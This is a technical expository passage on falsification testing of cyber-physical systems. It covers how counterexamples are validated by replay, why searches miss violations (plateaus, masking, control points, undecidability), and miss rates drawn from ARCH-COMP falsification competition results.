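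In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a neural network to predict a system's state from its initial state, its input and the time. They then search the network for counterexamples with algorithms designed to make neural networks fail. They simulate each apparent counterexample on the actual system, and if it is spurious, they remove it from the set of allowed inputs and search again. Since inputs vary continuously, removing one point leaves its neighbours, where the network probably makes a similar mistake. FalConN and ARIsTEO instead add the run from a spurious counterexample to their data and refine the surrogate model, which corrects the error in the region where it occurred.

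Kundu and colleagues also have a method that takes less computation and avoids the problem. They fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, to predict the robustness. The answers that lead to a negative prediction define a region of inputs, and the tool simulates the actual system on random inputs from that region. It reports only the simulations that violate the requirement, so an error in the tree can waste simulations but can't produce a spurious counterexample.

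### The wrong inputs or the wrong requirement

Even a perfectly computed trajectory proves nothing if the test doesn't allow its input. This could affect the counterexamples of Kötz and colleagues, who let the optimiser choose the magnet's reference position freely within its bounds. The optimiser found inputs in which the reference changes so rapidly that the magnet never has time to settle, which violates the recovery requirement. But the competition's rules require jumps in the reference to be at least three seconds apart, even when tools may otherwise choose their own inputs. That is just enough time for the magnet to recover as the requirement demands.

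The violations are real for the inputs that Kötz and colleagues searched, but some may use inputs that the competition does not allow. This makes FalConN's low experiment counts harder to compare with those of the other tools. It also matters to an engineer, who might not blame a controller for failing to settle on a target that keeps moving.

The formula can also be wrong. It may be narrower than its purpose, like the speed limit that covers only the first 20 seconds of the simulated car's run. A car that first passes 120 just after that satisfies the formula, but an engineer who cares about speeding would probably not call it safe. A formula can also be too strict and forbid harmless behaviour, so that its counterexamples are genuine violations but show no danger. No numerical check can detect either mistake, so someone has to look at the trajectory and judge whether it is unsafe.

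### Replaying the input

Testers usually deal with numerical and surrogate errors by replaying the input. The tester discards the optimiser's predicted trajectory, reruns the system under test from the same initial state with the same input, and computes the robustness of the new trajectory with exact minima and maxima. One run is enough to remove the effects of solver gaps, collocation error, smoothing and a wrong surrogate. In one example from Kötz and colleagues, the optimiser predicted a robustness of −2.13, and the replay confirmed the violation with a robustness of −2.014.

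Replay works best when the system is deterministic, so the same initial state and input always produce the same trajectory. Kundu and colleagues restrict their method to such systems. Some of their models allow a switch between modes at any moment within a period, and they make these deterministic by always switching at the first opportunity. This can miss violations that need a later switch, but it can't create false ones, because the original model also allows the early switch. If a system has unrecorded randomness, a replay that violates the requirement is still a counterexample, but one that satisfies it doesn't show that the original report was false.

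The size of the violation also matters. If every margin h(x(t)) in the requirement is wrong by at most ε at every moment, the robustness is also wrong by at most ε, because taking minima and maxima and flipping signs can't enlarge an error. A computed robustness below −ε therefore guarantees a real violation. The car that reached 120.2 had a robustness of −0.21, so an error of less than 0.2% in the simulated speed could turn that violation into a near miss. A car that reached 130 would leave much more room for error.

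To apply this rule with certainty, an engineer needs a guaranteed bound on the error. Interval arithmetic can supply one when the system's equations are known. It replaces each number with an interval that contains the true value, and rounds the endpoints outwards so that rounding error can't exclude it. A validated integrator uses such intervals to enclose the exact solution of a differential equation throughout each time step, including between samples.

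The equation dx/dt = −x is again simple enough to do by hand. Starting from x = 1, guess that x stays between 0.8 and 1 for the first 0.2 seconds. Its rate of change is then between −1 and −0.8, so it can fall by at most 0.2, which confirms the guess. (A standard theorem about differential equations makes this argument rigorous.) Taylor's theorem now gives

x(0.2) = 1 − 0.2 + 0.02c,

where c is the value of x at some moment during the step and therefore lies between 0.8 and 1. The exact value of x(0.2) must be between 0.816 and 0.820. If the requirement is that x stay above 0.83, the robustness is at most −0.01 and the violation is proved. If the requirement is that x stay above 0.819, the margin at time 0.2 lies between −0.003 and 0.001, which leaves the answer open. The true value, 0.8187, does violate the requirement, but proving it takes shorter steps or a more accurate formula.

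One moment at which the whole interval is unsafe is enough to show that an "always" requirement is violated. Showing that an "eventually" requirement is violated takes more work, because the intervals must exclude the required event throughout the window. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) compares formal verification tools for nonlinear systems, including Ariadne and DynIbex, which can compute intervals that enclose a trajectory. They need the system's equations, so they can't do this for a black box.

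Whether this extra work is necessary depends on what the engineer has chosen as the system under test. If the system is the simulator itself, any integration error is part of its behaviour, so a replay in the same simulator with the same settings is enough to confirm the violation. If the system is the differential equation that the simulator approximates, the replay is strong evidence of a violation but does not prove it.

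### Validation in the falsification competition

The falsification competition began to check reported violations independently in 2021. Participants run their tools on their own computers and submit the initial conditions and input of each reported violation, along with the robustness if they have it. A separate program, the validator, then replays the inputs on reference models. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes the first attempt, which uncovered many mistakes. One file gave the car's maximum brake value as 350 instead of 325. The developers of the tool Breach had copied a requirement incorrectly, and a result from another tool, S-TaLiRo, contained a copy-and-paste error. The validator also had errors. It was built into FalStar, a competing tool, whose wrong version of one requirement it used, and it initially rejected correct results from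 other tools.

Small numerical differences were so common that the organisers accepted slightly positive robustness values if a tool had reported a violation. For the requirement that the car stay below 120, the tolerance was 1.2, or 1% of the limit. A reported violation in which the car peaked at 119.6 would therefore have been validated.

For the magnet, the tolerance was 0.1, which Ernst and colleagues call somewhat loose. It made checking the verdict meaningless for the 3% recovery requirement. The robustness there is built from the permitted deviation minus the actual deviation, so it can't exceed the permitted deviation, which is at most 0.005 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.095. So every possible trajectory falls within the tolerance. The validator could still reject an input outside the permitted range, but it couldn't detect a false report of a violation.

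Even with these tolerances, the validator rejected many reports from FalCAuN, a tool that learns a simplified model with discrete time steps and searches that model. Three of the requirements say that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must also stay below a certain speed early in the run:

| Speed limit | Runs | Violations reported by FalCAuN | Violations confirmed |
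|---|---|---|---|
| 35 for 4 seconds | 50 | 46 | 12 |
| 50 for 8 seconds | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| 65 for 20 seconds | 100 | 77 | 0 |

Ernst and colleagues explain that FalCAuN's trajectories narrowly missed violating the requirements. It is easy to report a false violation because a car that exceeds the speed limit violates the requirement only if its engine never reaches 3,000 revolutions per minute, and a tool can overlook a brief peak in engine speed between two samples.

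By 2025, the validator checked that each result's input stayed within the permitted ranges, that the verdict was correct, and that the reported robustness agreed with the verdict. These checks do not cover the shape of the input, such as how often it jumps. Ernst and colleagues considered checking the shape in 2021 but left it out because it wasn't straightforward. An input like FalConN's rapidly changing reference could therefore pass the range check even if it broke the rule about jumps.

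Khandait and colleagues report that the validator again failed to confirm some of FalCAuN's results, and they attribute this to FalCAuN's discrete-time semantics, under which formulas are evaluated only at separate points in time. One requirement involves a line of five cars. At every moment in the first 65 seconds, a 5-second stretch in which the last two cars stay at least 8 apart must begin within the next 30 seconds. FalCAuN sampled this system every 5 seconds. Suppose the cars are far enough apart from second 2 to second 8, but too close at seconds 0 and 10. A safe 5-second stretch exists, but only the sample at second 5 falls inside it, so a tool that requires two safe samples in a row misses it. The version of FalCAuN used in 2025 also records the highest and lowest values between samples, which prevents such errors in formulas without nested time operators, but this formula has three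 nested operators.

Another dispute arose from rounding. The requirement concerned an engine's fuel controller, and the test allowed only throttle angles below 61.2 degrees. The benchmark's other operating mode begins at 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO had used angles just below the limit, but the results file kept only a few decimal places, to limit its size, and rounded them to exactly 61.2. The validator correctly rejected the input in the file, although ARIsTEO's developers were also right that the input they had tested was allowed. Writing more digits to the file or replaying the rounded input before submitting it would have avoided the problem.

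The organisers settled a disagreement about the magnet less convincingly. The validator classified several inputs from ARIsTEO and ATheNA as not violating the requirement. A manual inspection found that they did violate it, and the organisers counted the results as correct. They had no time to find the fault in the validator, whose developer had not taken part that year. The manual inspection may well have been right, but because the cause of the disagreement is unknown, readers have to trust it over the independent check. In 2026, Khandait and colleagues still listed the discrepancies between the tools and the validator as still to be investigated.

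The discrepancy is even larger for Part-X, a method that also estimates what share of the allowed inputs violate a requirement. On AFC27, a fuel controller requirement, it reported a violation in all ten runs, but the validator confirmed none. Part-X estimated that 59% to 73% of the allowed inputs violate AFC27. If so, random testing would almost always find a violation within a few simulations, yet it found none in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. Other tools found confirmed violations of AFC27, so violations exist, but those reported by Part-X should not count until someone explains the mismatch.

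### Sound for the model and sound for the world

A counterexample confirmed in a simulator proves that the simulated system is unsafe, so a falsifier that reports only confirmed counterexamples is sound for the model. It is sound for the physical system only if that system can also produce every reported violation, which depends on how well the simulator represents the machine, its surroundings and the inputs it will meet.

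Several models may separate the search from the machine. The developers of zlscheck, a tool in the 2021 competition, rewrote every benchmark in another programming language so that they could compute gradients. They then replayed each violation on the original simulation and discarded any that did not recur. This made their results sound for the original simulation, which is itself only a model of a car or an aircraft. Ernst and colleagues found that even replaying results in the next release of MATLAB changed them by 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁴. Differences that small rarely matter, but a simulator's errors in modelling tyre grip or airflow can be far larger.

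The most direct way to confirm a violation outside the simulator is to replay the input on the real machine. This is practical for a magnet above a coil, but not for the competition's F-16 benchmark, where the violation is the aircraft hitting the ground. When replay is impractical, engineers must rely on other evidence, such as measurements of the simulator's accuracy under similar conditions. That evidence may be limited, because a falsifier often drives a system to extremes where nobody has taken measurements.

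A counterexample that does not reproduce on the real system can still be useful, because it shows where the simulator is wrong. Ernst and colleagues point out that near misses are also often of interest in practice, because they show that a design has too little margin for error. A car that reaches 119.6 in simulation has not broken a limit of 120, but an engineer who knows that the simulator can be wrong by 1% has good reason to change the design.

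## Why the search can miss a violation that exists

A search can miss a violation because its set-up excludes the violating input, or because the optimiser does not find that input even though the set-up allows it. More computing time or a better optimiser may help only in the second case.

### One search result for an unsafe system and a safe one

A point starts at 0 on a line and moves for one second at a constant velocity w, which the tester chooses between −1 and 1.2. It ends at x(1) = w. The safety margin is

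h(x) = x⁴ − 0.5x³ − x² + 0.3,

and the system is unsafe if h(x(1)) is negative, so the robustness is simply h(w). The polynomial, without the constant 0.3, comes from Dawson and Fan (2023), in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, who use it to introduce a problem they then study in power grids.

A gradient-based search needs the slope,

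h′(w) = 4w³ − 1.5w² − 2w,

which is zero at −0.544, 0 and 0.919. The table also shows a second system, which has 0.6 in place of 0.3:

| w | Slope in both systems | Margin with 0.3 | Margin with 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.5 | 0.800 | 1.100 |
| −0.544 | 0 | 0.172 | 0.472 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 0.919 | 0 | −0.219 | 0.081 |
| 1.2 | 2.35 | 0.070 | 0.370 |

The system with 0.3 is unsafe because every w between about 0.557 and 1.168, or 28% of the allowed range, is a violation. But a search that starts at a negative w and moves downhill in small steps never reaches them. Its steps increase w below −0.544 and decrease w between −0.544 and 0, so every negative start leads to −0.544. If each step is 0.1 times the slope, a search from −1 moves to −0.65, −0.61 and −0.58, and eventually settles at −0.544 with a margin of +0.172. A search that starts at exactly 0, which an engineer with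 no better guess might well choose, doesn't move because the slope there is zero.

The outcome also depends on the optimiser's settings. With steps of 0.5 times the slope, the same search from −1 overshoots the local minimum in one step and finds the violation at 0.75, where the margin is −0.157. Restarting from a random w would also find the violation more than half the time.

The system with 0.6 is safe, since its lowest margin is 0.081. Changing the constant doesn't change the slope, so a search from −1 visits the same points and again stops at −0.544 with a positive margin. In both cases the engineer learns that the search converged and found no violation.

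The engineer also cannot tell whether a system is safe from the margin at the stopping point, even though that margin is larger in the safe system than in the unsafe one. Suppose a third system has the same margin as the unsafe system for negative x and a margin of 0.3 everywhere else. It is safe, but a small-step search from the left produces exactly the same numbers as in the unsafe system. To tell these two systems apart, the engineer needs information about positive values of w, which the search never tried.

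### Constraints that have no solution nearby

Some tools treat the violation as a constraint that the solver must satisfy. In the example, this constraint is h(w) ≤ 0. From a negative starting value of w, the solver again ends at w = −0.544, where h(w) is 0.172 and any small change in w increases it.

At such a point Ipopt prints "Converged to a point of local infeasibility. Problem may be infeasible." COIN-OR suggests that users who believe a solution exists try a different starting point. This advice is hard to apply in falsification, because the engineer runs the search to find out whether a solution exists.

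Convergence theorems for these solvers don't exclude this outcome. *A condensing approach for linear-quadratic optimization with geometric constraints* (2025) studies a method that adds a penalty for broken constraints to the objective. It proves that any limit point of the method that breaks the constraints is stationary for the constraint violation, meaning that no small change reduces the violation to first order. The point −0.544 fits this description. *Implicit augmented Lagrangian and generalized optimization* (2023) proves a similar result for a related method, and notes that one can't expect computationally practical local techniques to find the global minimum of any measure of infeasibility.

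Sequential convex programming, a common method for trajectory problems, can fail in a further way. It replaces each curved constraint by its tangent at the current point, solves the resulting convex problem, moves to the solution and repeats. *Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation* (2021) describes how the convex problem can have no solution although the original one does, and calls this artificial infeasibility. The polynomial shows both of the cases that it describes. At w = −0.544 the tangent is horizontal, so the constraint h(w) ≤ 0 becomes 0.172 ≤ 0, which no w satisfies. At w = −1 the constraint becomes

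0.8 − 3.5(w + 1) ≤ 0,

or w ≥ −0.77. This has solutions, but the method usually allows only moves within a trust region, where it expects the tangent to be accurate. If the trust region permits moves of at most 0.1, none of the solutions is within reach.

Engineers often prevent artificial infeasibility by adding fictitious forces to the equations of motion and penalising their use heavily. *Attitude Trajectory Optimization for Agile Satellites in Autonomous Remote Sensing Constellation* (2021) does this for satellites that turn to photograph the ground, and calls the forces virtual controls. Every convex problem then has a solution, but the final trajectory may depend on a force that the real system lacks. According to the paper, a closely related method that also adds such slack terms can converge to a solution that is infeasible for the original problem. In falsification, a replay would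 show that the violation was false, but the search would have ended without finding a real one.

### Flat robustness

The polynomial has a useful slope almost everywhere, but requirements on discrete signals often give the optimiser no slope to follow. In *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, Ernst and Fejlek (2024) consider one such requirement on the simulated car. A run violates it only if the speed exceeds 50 at some time in the first 10 seconds, the car is in first gear at some time in the next 10, and it is in fourth gear at some time in the 10 after that.

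Suppose a run does everything except return to first gear, and the lowest gear between seconds 10 and 20 is third. The formula compares the gear with 2, so the robustness is 3 − 2 = 1. A slightly different throttle setting usually leaves the gears unchanged, so the robustness stays exactly 1. When a larger change produces a different gear, the robustness jumps. Ernst and Fejlek tried this search with CMA-ES, an optimiser that maintains a group of trial inputs and shifts the group towards the better ones. CMA-ES almost always stopped immediately because neighbouring inputs all had the same robustness.

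The language-model falsifier of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also missed violations. Two of the competition's requirements say that once the car shifts into first or fourth gear, it must stay in that gear for 2.5 seconds. The main model found no violation of either in ten runs of up to 100 simulations each, while FReaK found violations of both in every run, after an average of 8.7 simulations for first gear and 2.4 for fourth. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the failures to plateaus, where the robustness stays at a fixed level such as 0.5.

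Plateaus can also occur when every output is continuous. In *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues observe that outputs often depend on yes-or-no conditions inside a controller, such as whether it has entered a particular operating mode. The robustness can then be flat over most of the input space, with violations in narrow valleys. A local search finds a valley only if one of its trial points lands inside it. Their tool, SITAR, therefore sometimes accepts a worse input, and restarts from a random one when it stops making progress.

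### One signal masking another

Robustness can also vary smoothly and still leave out the information that the optimiser needs. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. One of their examples requires that whenever the engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute, the car must be moving faster than 20. At each moment the robustness is

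max(4000 − engine speed, car speed − 20).

Suppose the engine speed is 3,000 and the car's speed is 25. The two margins are 1,000 and 5, and the robustness is the larger, 1,000. Slowing the car to 15 would make the second margin negative, as a violation requires, but the robustness would still be 1,000. The optimiser can therefore reduce the robustness only by raising the engine speed, which in most driving also makes the car go faster.

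The choice of units can make this worse. In revolutions per hour instead of per minute, the first margin is 60,000 instead of 1,000. The car and its violations are the same, but the optimiser minimises a different function and may behave differently.

When a requirement joins two conditions with "and", its robustness is the smaller of their margins, so the quantity with the smaller numbers dominates. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) uses the requirement that the car's speed stay below 120 and its engine speed below 4,780. At a speed of 60 and an engine speed of 3,000, the margins are 60 and 1,780, so the robustness is 60. According to the paper, ordinary falsifiers will probably try only to break the speed limit. The robustness would turn negative as soon as the engine speed passed 4,780, but it doesn't reflect the engine's approach to that limit until the engine's margin becomes the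 smaller one.

Ernst and Fejlek's experiments show that adding a clause to a requirement can keep the search from finding a violation. The original requirement was that whenever the engine reaches 4,770 revolutions per minute, it must stay above 1,000 for the next second. They ran CMA-ES 50 times, each from a random input, and 12 runs found a violation within 2,500 simulations. They then used "and" to add a second requirement, that if the car reaches a speed of 100 in the first 29 seconds, it must stay above 64 during the final second. None of the runs found a violation of the combined requirement, even though any simulation that violates the original also violates the combined one. The likely reason is masking, because the speed margins are in the tens and the engine margins are often in the hundreds or thousands.

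Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the margins. At each step their method picks one part of the requirement and tries to reduce the robustness of that part alone. It usually picks the part on which it has made the most progress so far, measured by

(first robustness − latest robustness) / first robustness.

A fall from 1,000 to 400 revolutions per minute gives 0.6, and so does the same fall in revolutions per hour, from 60,000 to 24,000. For requirements with "or", the method measures one part only at moments when the other part is already false, since a violation needs both to be false at once. In tests, multiplying outputs of the simulated systems by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and adjusting the requirements to match, hardly affected the method. The method does depend on being able to make each part false separately, because otherwise there are no moments at which to measure the other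 part.

### Searching without robustness

A tool that ignores robustness avoids plateaus and masking, but it can still miss violations. Rapidly exploring random trees, a method from robot motion planning, grow a tree of simulated states. Each step picks a random target value and time, then extends the tree from the nearest existing state. This spreads the tree quickly over the states the system can reach.

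Ernst and Fejlek give a simple case in which this isn't enough. A quantity y starts at 0 and can rise or fall by at most 1 per second for 30 seconds. It must not go both above 6 and below −6 in the same run. Violating this requirement is easy, since y can reach 6 after 6 seconds and −6 after another 12. But the tree soon has some branches that go up and others that go down. A low target late in the run is then usually nearest to a branch that has been low all along, so the tree extends that branch instead of bringing a high one down. The tree covers nearly all reachable values of y without containing a trajectory that goes both above 6 and below −6. Ernst and Fejlek's tool explores whole output signals for this reason.

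A search can miss a violation even when it tries an input that causes one. Plaku and colleagues simulate hybrid systems in small time steps and warn that numerical error can make a simulation miss a mode switch or take the wrong one. The simulated trajectory may then be safe even though the real system, given the same input, would enter an unsafe mode.

### Running out of simulations

Even a search that is making progress can stop before it finds a violation. In a bouncing-ball example from Zutshi and colleagues, the ball starts near x = 0 and the unsafe region is a small box 330 units away. Only 3 of 100,000 random simulations hit the box. At that rate, 1,500 random simulations, the maximum in the falsification competition, would have about a 4% chance of finding a violation. S-TaLiRo, which minimises robustness by simulated annealing, ran for an hour and found only a near miss. The splicing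 method found a violation within two seconds, after Zutshi and colleagues had specified the number of bounces.

The limit on simulations can determine whether a search is reported as a success or a failure. On the magnet's 3% recovery requirement, the main model of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues succeeded in one of ten runs, at the 97th of 100 allowed simulations. With a limit of 95, it would have had no successes. They set the limit as low as 100 to save money and acknowledge that this may understate their success rate. Similarly, random testing violated the first-gear requirement in one run out of ten, after 923 simulations.

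Running more simulations helps less as the number of input variables grows. If the throttle and brake are each set six times during a run, and each setting can take ten values, there are 10¹² possible combinations. At one simulation per second, trying them all would take more than 30,000 years.

### Violations outside the searched space

In all these cases the optimiser could have tried the violating input, but the set-up of a search can also rule that input out. Suppose that a tester of the unsafe polynomial system tries only three evenly spaced velocities, −1, 0.1 and 1.2. The margins are 0.80, 0.29 and 0.07, all positive, so none of the three is a violation. The search is complete for those inputs because it tries every one, and a better optimiser would not have found a violation among them either. Halving the spacing adds −0.45 and 0.65, and the margin at 0.65 is −0.08, which is a violation.

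In practice, the most common restriction comes from reducing the input signal to a few numbers. Ramezani explains in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) that these numbers determine the signal's type and shape. Engineers often let the optimiser pick values only at fixed times, called control points, and use a rule to fill in the values between them.

For the car, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, evenly spaced over 50 seconds. The optimiser can therefore set the brake only at 0, 25 and 50 seconds. The curves between these times do not overshoot, so the brake can't rise and then fall between 0 and 25 seconds. If the car had a fault that appeared only when the driver tapped the brake at 10 seconds and released it at 12, this search could not find it.

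Deshmukh and colleagues point out that engineers need to understand the system well to choose the number of control points. Too few can exclude the input that causes a failure, and too many make the search space too large for the optimiser to search efficiently. SITAR therefore starts with a coarse grid of times and values and refines it if the search finds no violation. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) starts with inputs held constant throughout the run. If these produce no violation, it adds one control point to one signal and searches again. Each new point adds two variables to the problem, its time and its value. Both methods keep the early searches small, but each must stop at some level of detail and can miss a violation that needs a more detailed input.

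A search can also miss violations that occur after its time horizon. Zutshi and colleagues' ball travels horizontally at no more than 10 units per second, so it needs almost 33 seconds to reach the unsafe box. They searched the first 40 seconds. With a horizon of 30 seconds, every run would have been safe, but even a proof of that would not have shown whether the ball stayed safe a few seconds later.

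A search that fixes the order of modes in advance can find only violations that follow that order. For the ball, this excluded no violations, because Zutshi and colleagues had first used Flow*, a tool that computes a set containing every reachable state, to show that any violation would need exactly five bounces. For the particle crossing a grid of 625 cells, they listed likely routes and narrowed the list with some guidance from the user, so they may have left out routes that lead to a violation. Unsuccessful routes ended with gaps totalling between 0.5 and 1, far larger than those on successful routes, and Zutshi and colleagues suggest using this difference to discard unpromising routes quickly. However, their solver finds only local minima, so this may discard a route that leads to a violation.

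When a search misses a violation, it can be hard to tell whether the optimiser or the set-up was at fault. For the fourth-gear requirement, the results of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show that it was the optimiser. A smaller language model using the same control points found a violation in one of its ten runs, after four simulations, so the searched space contained a violation that the main model missed. None of their three models found a violation of the first-gear requirement. The cause could be the plateaus, the limit of 100 simulations or the control points. FReaK's success doesn't show which, because the competition let each tool use its own input shapes.

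### Limits on every algorithm

A better algorithm could avoid many of these failures, but every algorithm has limits. If a tester knows only the results of the runs, some other system always fits those results but behaves differently on an untried input, as in the polynomial example.

Knowing the equations removes that obstacle, but the problem may still take too long to solve. Non-convex optimisation is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Falsification inherits this hardness even for very simple systems. Take n separate points, each starting at 0 and moving for one second at its own constant velocity wᵢ between −1 and 1. Choose positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ with total A, and let the margin be

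(a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ)² + (1 − w₁²) + … + (1 − wₙ²) − 1/(4A).

Without the last term, the expression is never negative. It is zero only if every wᵢ is 1 or −1 and the weighted sum is zero, which means the numbers split into two groups with equal totals. The last term is small enough that the margin can be negative only when such a split exists. If the margin is negative, rounding each wᵢ to 1 or −1 gives a weighted sum smaller than 1 in absolute value, and since this sum is a whole number, it must be zero. For 3, 5 and 8, the velocities 1, 1 and −1 are a violation because 3 + 5 = 8. For 3, 5 and 9, there is no violation because no such split exists.

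Deciding whether a list of numbers has an equal split is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. An algorithm that always decided quickly whether a violation exists would therefore solve every NP-complete problem quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

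NP-hardness concerns the time an algorithm needs in the worst case as problems grow. It doesn't imply that any particular problem is hard, or that typical engineering problems are. The one-dimensional polynomial, for example, takes a few lines of algebra. NP-hardness also doesn't rule out an algorithm that always gives the right answer eventually, such as trying all 2ⁿ combinations of 1 and −1 in the splitting problem.

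Undecidability is a stronger limit, because it rules out even a slow algorithm. For general hybrid systems, no algorithm always stops with the correct answer to whether a given system can reach a given unsafe set. The usual proof turns a computer program into a hybrid system. Each line becomes a mode, and a counter with value n becomes a continuous variable with value 2⁻ⁿ, so adding one to the counter halves the variable. The program halts exactly when the system reaches a certain mode. An algorithm that decided reachability would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

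Deshmukh and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable even for simple hybrid systems. In 1995, Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya established much of the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases. They studied systems in which each mode keeps every variable's rate of change within a fixed range and conditions compare variables only with constants. Reachability in these systems is decidable if every variable whose range of rates changes at a switch is also reset there, but it is undecidable in general without those resets.

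These results apply to whole classes of systems, so a particular hybrid system may be easy to prove safe even if its class is undecidable. The usual undecidability proof also allows the system to run forever, whereas a falsifier stops at a time horizon. A horizon alone doesn't always make the problem decidable, because a model may switch modes any number of times before reaching it. For the systems that Henzinger and colleagues studied, the problem becomes decidable if the number of switches is also limited, because it then reduces to a finite number of linear programmes.

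For the same systems, a falsifier can eventually find every violation despite undecidability. It can check all sequences of one switch, then of two, and so on, solving a linear programme for each. Any violation takes a finite number of switches to reach, so the falsifier will find it. If none exists, the falsifier may run forever, because there is no general rule for when it can stop and declare the system safe.

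## How often searches miss violations known to exist

To count misses, a tester needs systems with known violations. The tester can run several search methods on the same system. Once one method finds a violation and a replay confirms it, every run of another method that finds no violation is a miss. Alternatively, the tester can build a violation into a system and check whether searches find it.

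Comparing methods with each other underestimates how often they miss violations, because it leaves out violations that every method missed. Suppose ten systems are unsafe and all the tools together find violations in six of them. A tool that succeeds on five of the six appears to miss one in six, but it has missed half. Planting violations in test systems removes this error, since the builder knows the full list. The miss rate then depends on how well the builder hid the violations, which may have little to do with how violations arise in engineering.

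### Ten runs per requirement

Most of the evidence from comparing methods comes from the annual falsification competition. Because most of the tools make random choices, each team in the 2025 edition ran its tool ten times on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. Khandait and colleagues also give results for random search, which draws every input at random without an optimiser.

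The table shows five requirements under the free-input rule. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the mean number of simulations in those runs. Ψ-TaLiRo's results come from Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the robustness values found so far and tests the inputs that look most promising.

| Requirement | Random search | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | Ψ-TaLiRo | FReaK |
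|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: the car stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10; 4.8 |
| CC4: the last two of five cars keep spreading out | 0 | 0 | 1; 561.0 | 0 | 10; 176.7 |
| SC: a steam condenser's pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 | Not run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10; 45.1 |
| AT6b: at low engine speed, the car stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10; 251.3 | 5; 397.0 | 9; 191.8 | 9; 544.6 | 10; 6.2 |
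| CC5: a rule linking the gaps between the front and rear cars | 10; 28.5 | 10; 31.4 | 10; 75.1 | 10; 42.3 | 10; 48.2 |

On AT1, random search found no violations in 15,000 simulations over ten runs, while FReaK needed about five simulations per run to find one. Violating inputs are rare because the car reaches only 120.2 at full throttle, barely over the limit. An input must therefore stay close to full throttle and zero brake throughout the first 20 seconds. If a violation needed five of the input's settings to lie in the most extreme tenth of their ranges, only one random input in 100,000 would qualify.

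ATheNA's failure on AT1 is more surprising, because its developers had written a formula that rewards a high throttle and a low brake, the right strategy, and had given it more weight than the robustness. ATheNA searches by simulated annealing, and it probably moved towards the correct corner of the input space without getting close enough. Ψ-TaLiRo's failure may have a simpler cause: its team gave it 1,500 simulations to share among all ten requirements on the car. Part-X, another algorithm in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, found a violation of AT1 in all ten runs, after 35 simulations on average.

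FReaK can reach such a corner almost at once. It fits a linear model to the simulations so far, with as many as 20 extra quantities computed from the state so that the model can imitate nonlinear motion. It then writes the model and the requirement as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver finds the model's least robust trajectory, and FReaK runs the actual simulation with the input that produces it. If the run is safe, FReaK adds it to the data and fits the model again.

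The whole-number variables represent the choices that make a requirement non-convex, such as which part of an "or" is true. The solver works through these choices systematically, so it doesn't get stuck in a local minimum of the model, although the model may be wrong. On AT1, FReaK may also benefit from the geometry of linear programmes, which always have an optimal solution at a corner of a bounded region. FalCAuN may have benefited in a similar way, because it tries only three throttle values (0, 50 and 100) and two brake values (0 and 325). It reported a violation of AT1 in every run.

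By contrast, about one random input in 28 violates CC5, so a run of 1,500 random simulations will almost never miss a violation, and an optimiser has little to improve on. Random search needed fewer simulations on average than any of the tools. On AT6b, random search found a violation in every run, while ARIsTEO missed it in five runs out of ten. ARIsTEO also failed to find a violation of the magnet's 3% recovery requirement in six runs, although random inputs violated it every time.

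ForeSee, which is designed to prevent one signal from masking another, has the most uneven results. It reported violations of CC4 in seven runs, where random search found none. On CC2, a simpler requirement on the same cars, it succeeded in only two runs, while random search succeeded in all ten after about 15 simulations.

### Adding up the misses

Khandait and colleagues do not calculate overall miss rates, but their results allow it. Seventeen requirements on the car with the automatic transmission, the line of five cars and the magnet have a known violation and a result for random search under the free-input rule. That makes 170 runs for each tool:

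| Method | Runs that missed a known violation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ARIsTEO | 51 | 30% |
| Random search | 39 | 23% |
| ATheNA | 36 | 21% |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 35 | 21% |
| FReaK | 0 | 0% |

By this measure, three of the four optimising tools did about as well as random search, or somewhat worse. The results were uneven across requirements, which can't be seen from the averages. All 39 misses by random search were on five of the seventeen requirements.

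The misses of different tools also tend to coincide. If random search, ARIsTEO and ATheNA missed violations independently, multiplying their overall miss rates would give the chance that all three miss in one run each, about 1.5%. Multiplying their miss rates for each requirement separately and then averaging the results gives about 15%. All three fail every time on AT1, so running all of them adds nothing there. ForeSee found a violation of AT1 in five runs out of ten, so four runs of it would probably reduce the chance of a miss to about 6%, but repeating ARIsTEO would probably not help.

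FReaK can miss violations despite its perfect score. A tool that fails in one run out of four has about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten runs on a given requirement. Under the prescribed-input rule, FReaK missed a violation of CCx, a requirement that all five cars keep their distance, in three runs out of ten. ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo found a violation in every run.

Two details make comparisons between the tools less exact. The mean for FReaK's seven successful runs on CCx is 1,723.6 simulations, which is above the limit, so either some runs exceeded the limit or the figure is wrong. Also, nobody ran random search on the steam condenser or three other requirements with free inputs, but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list these cases as zero successes out of ten in their comparison, which makes random search look worse than the evidence supports.

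### The same requirement with different inputs

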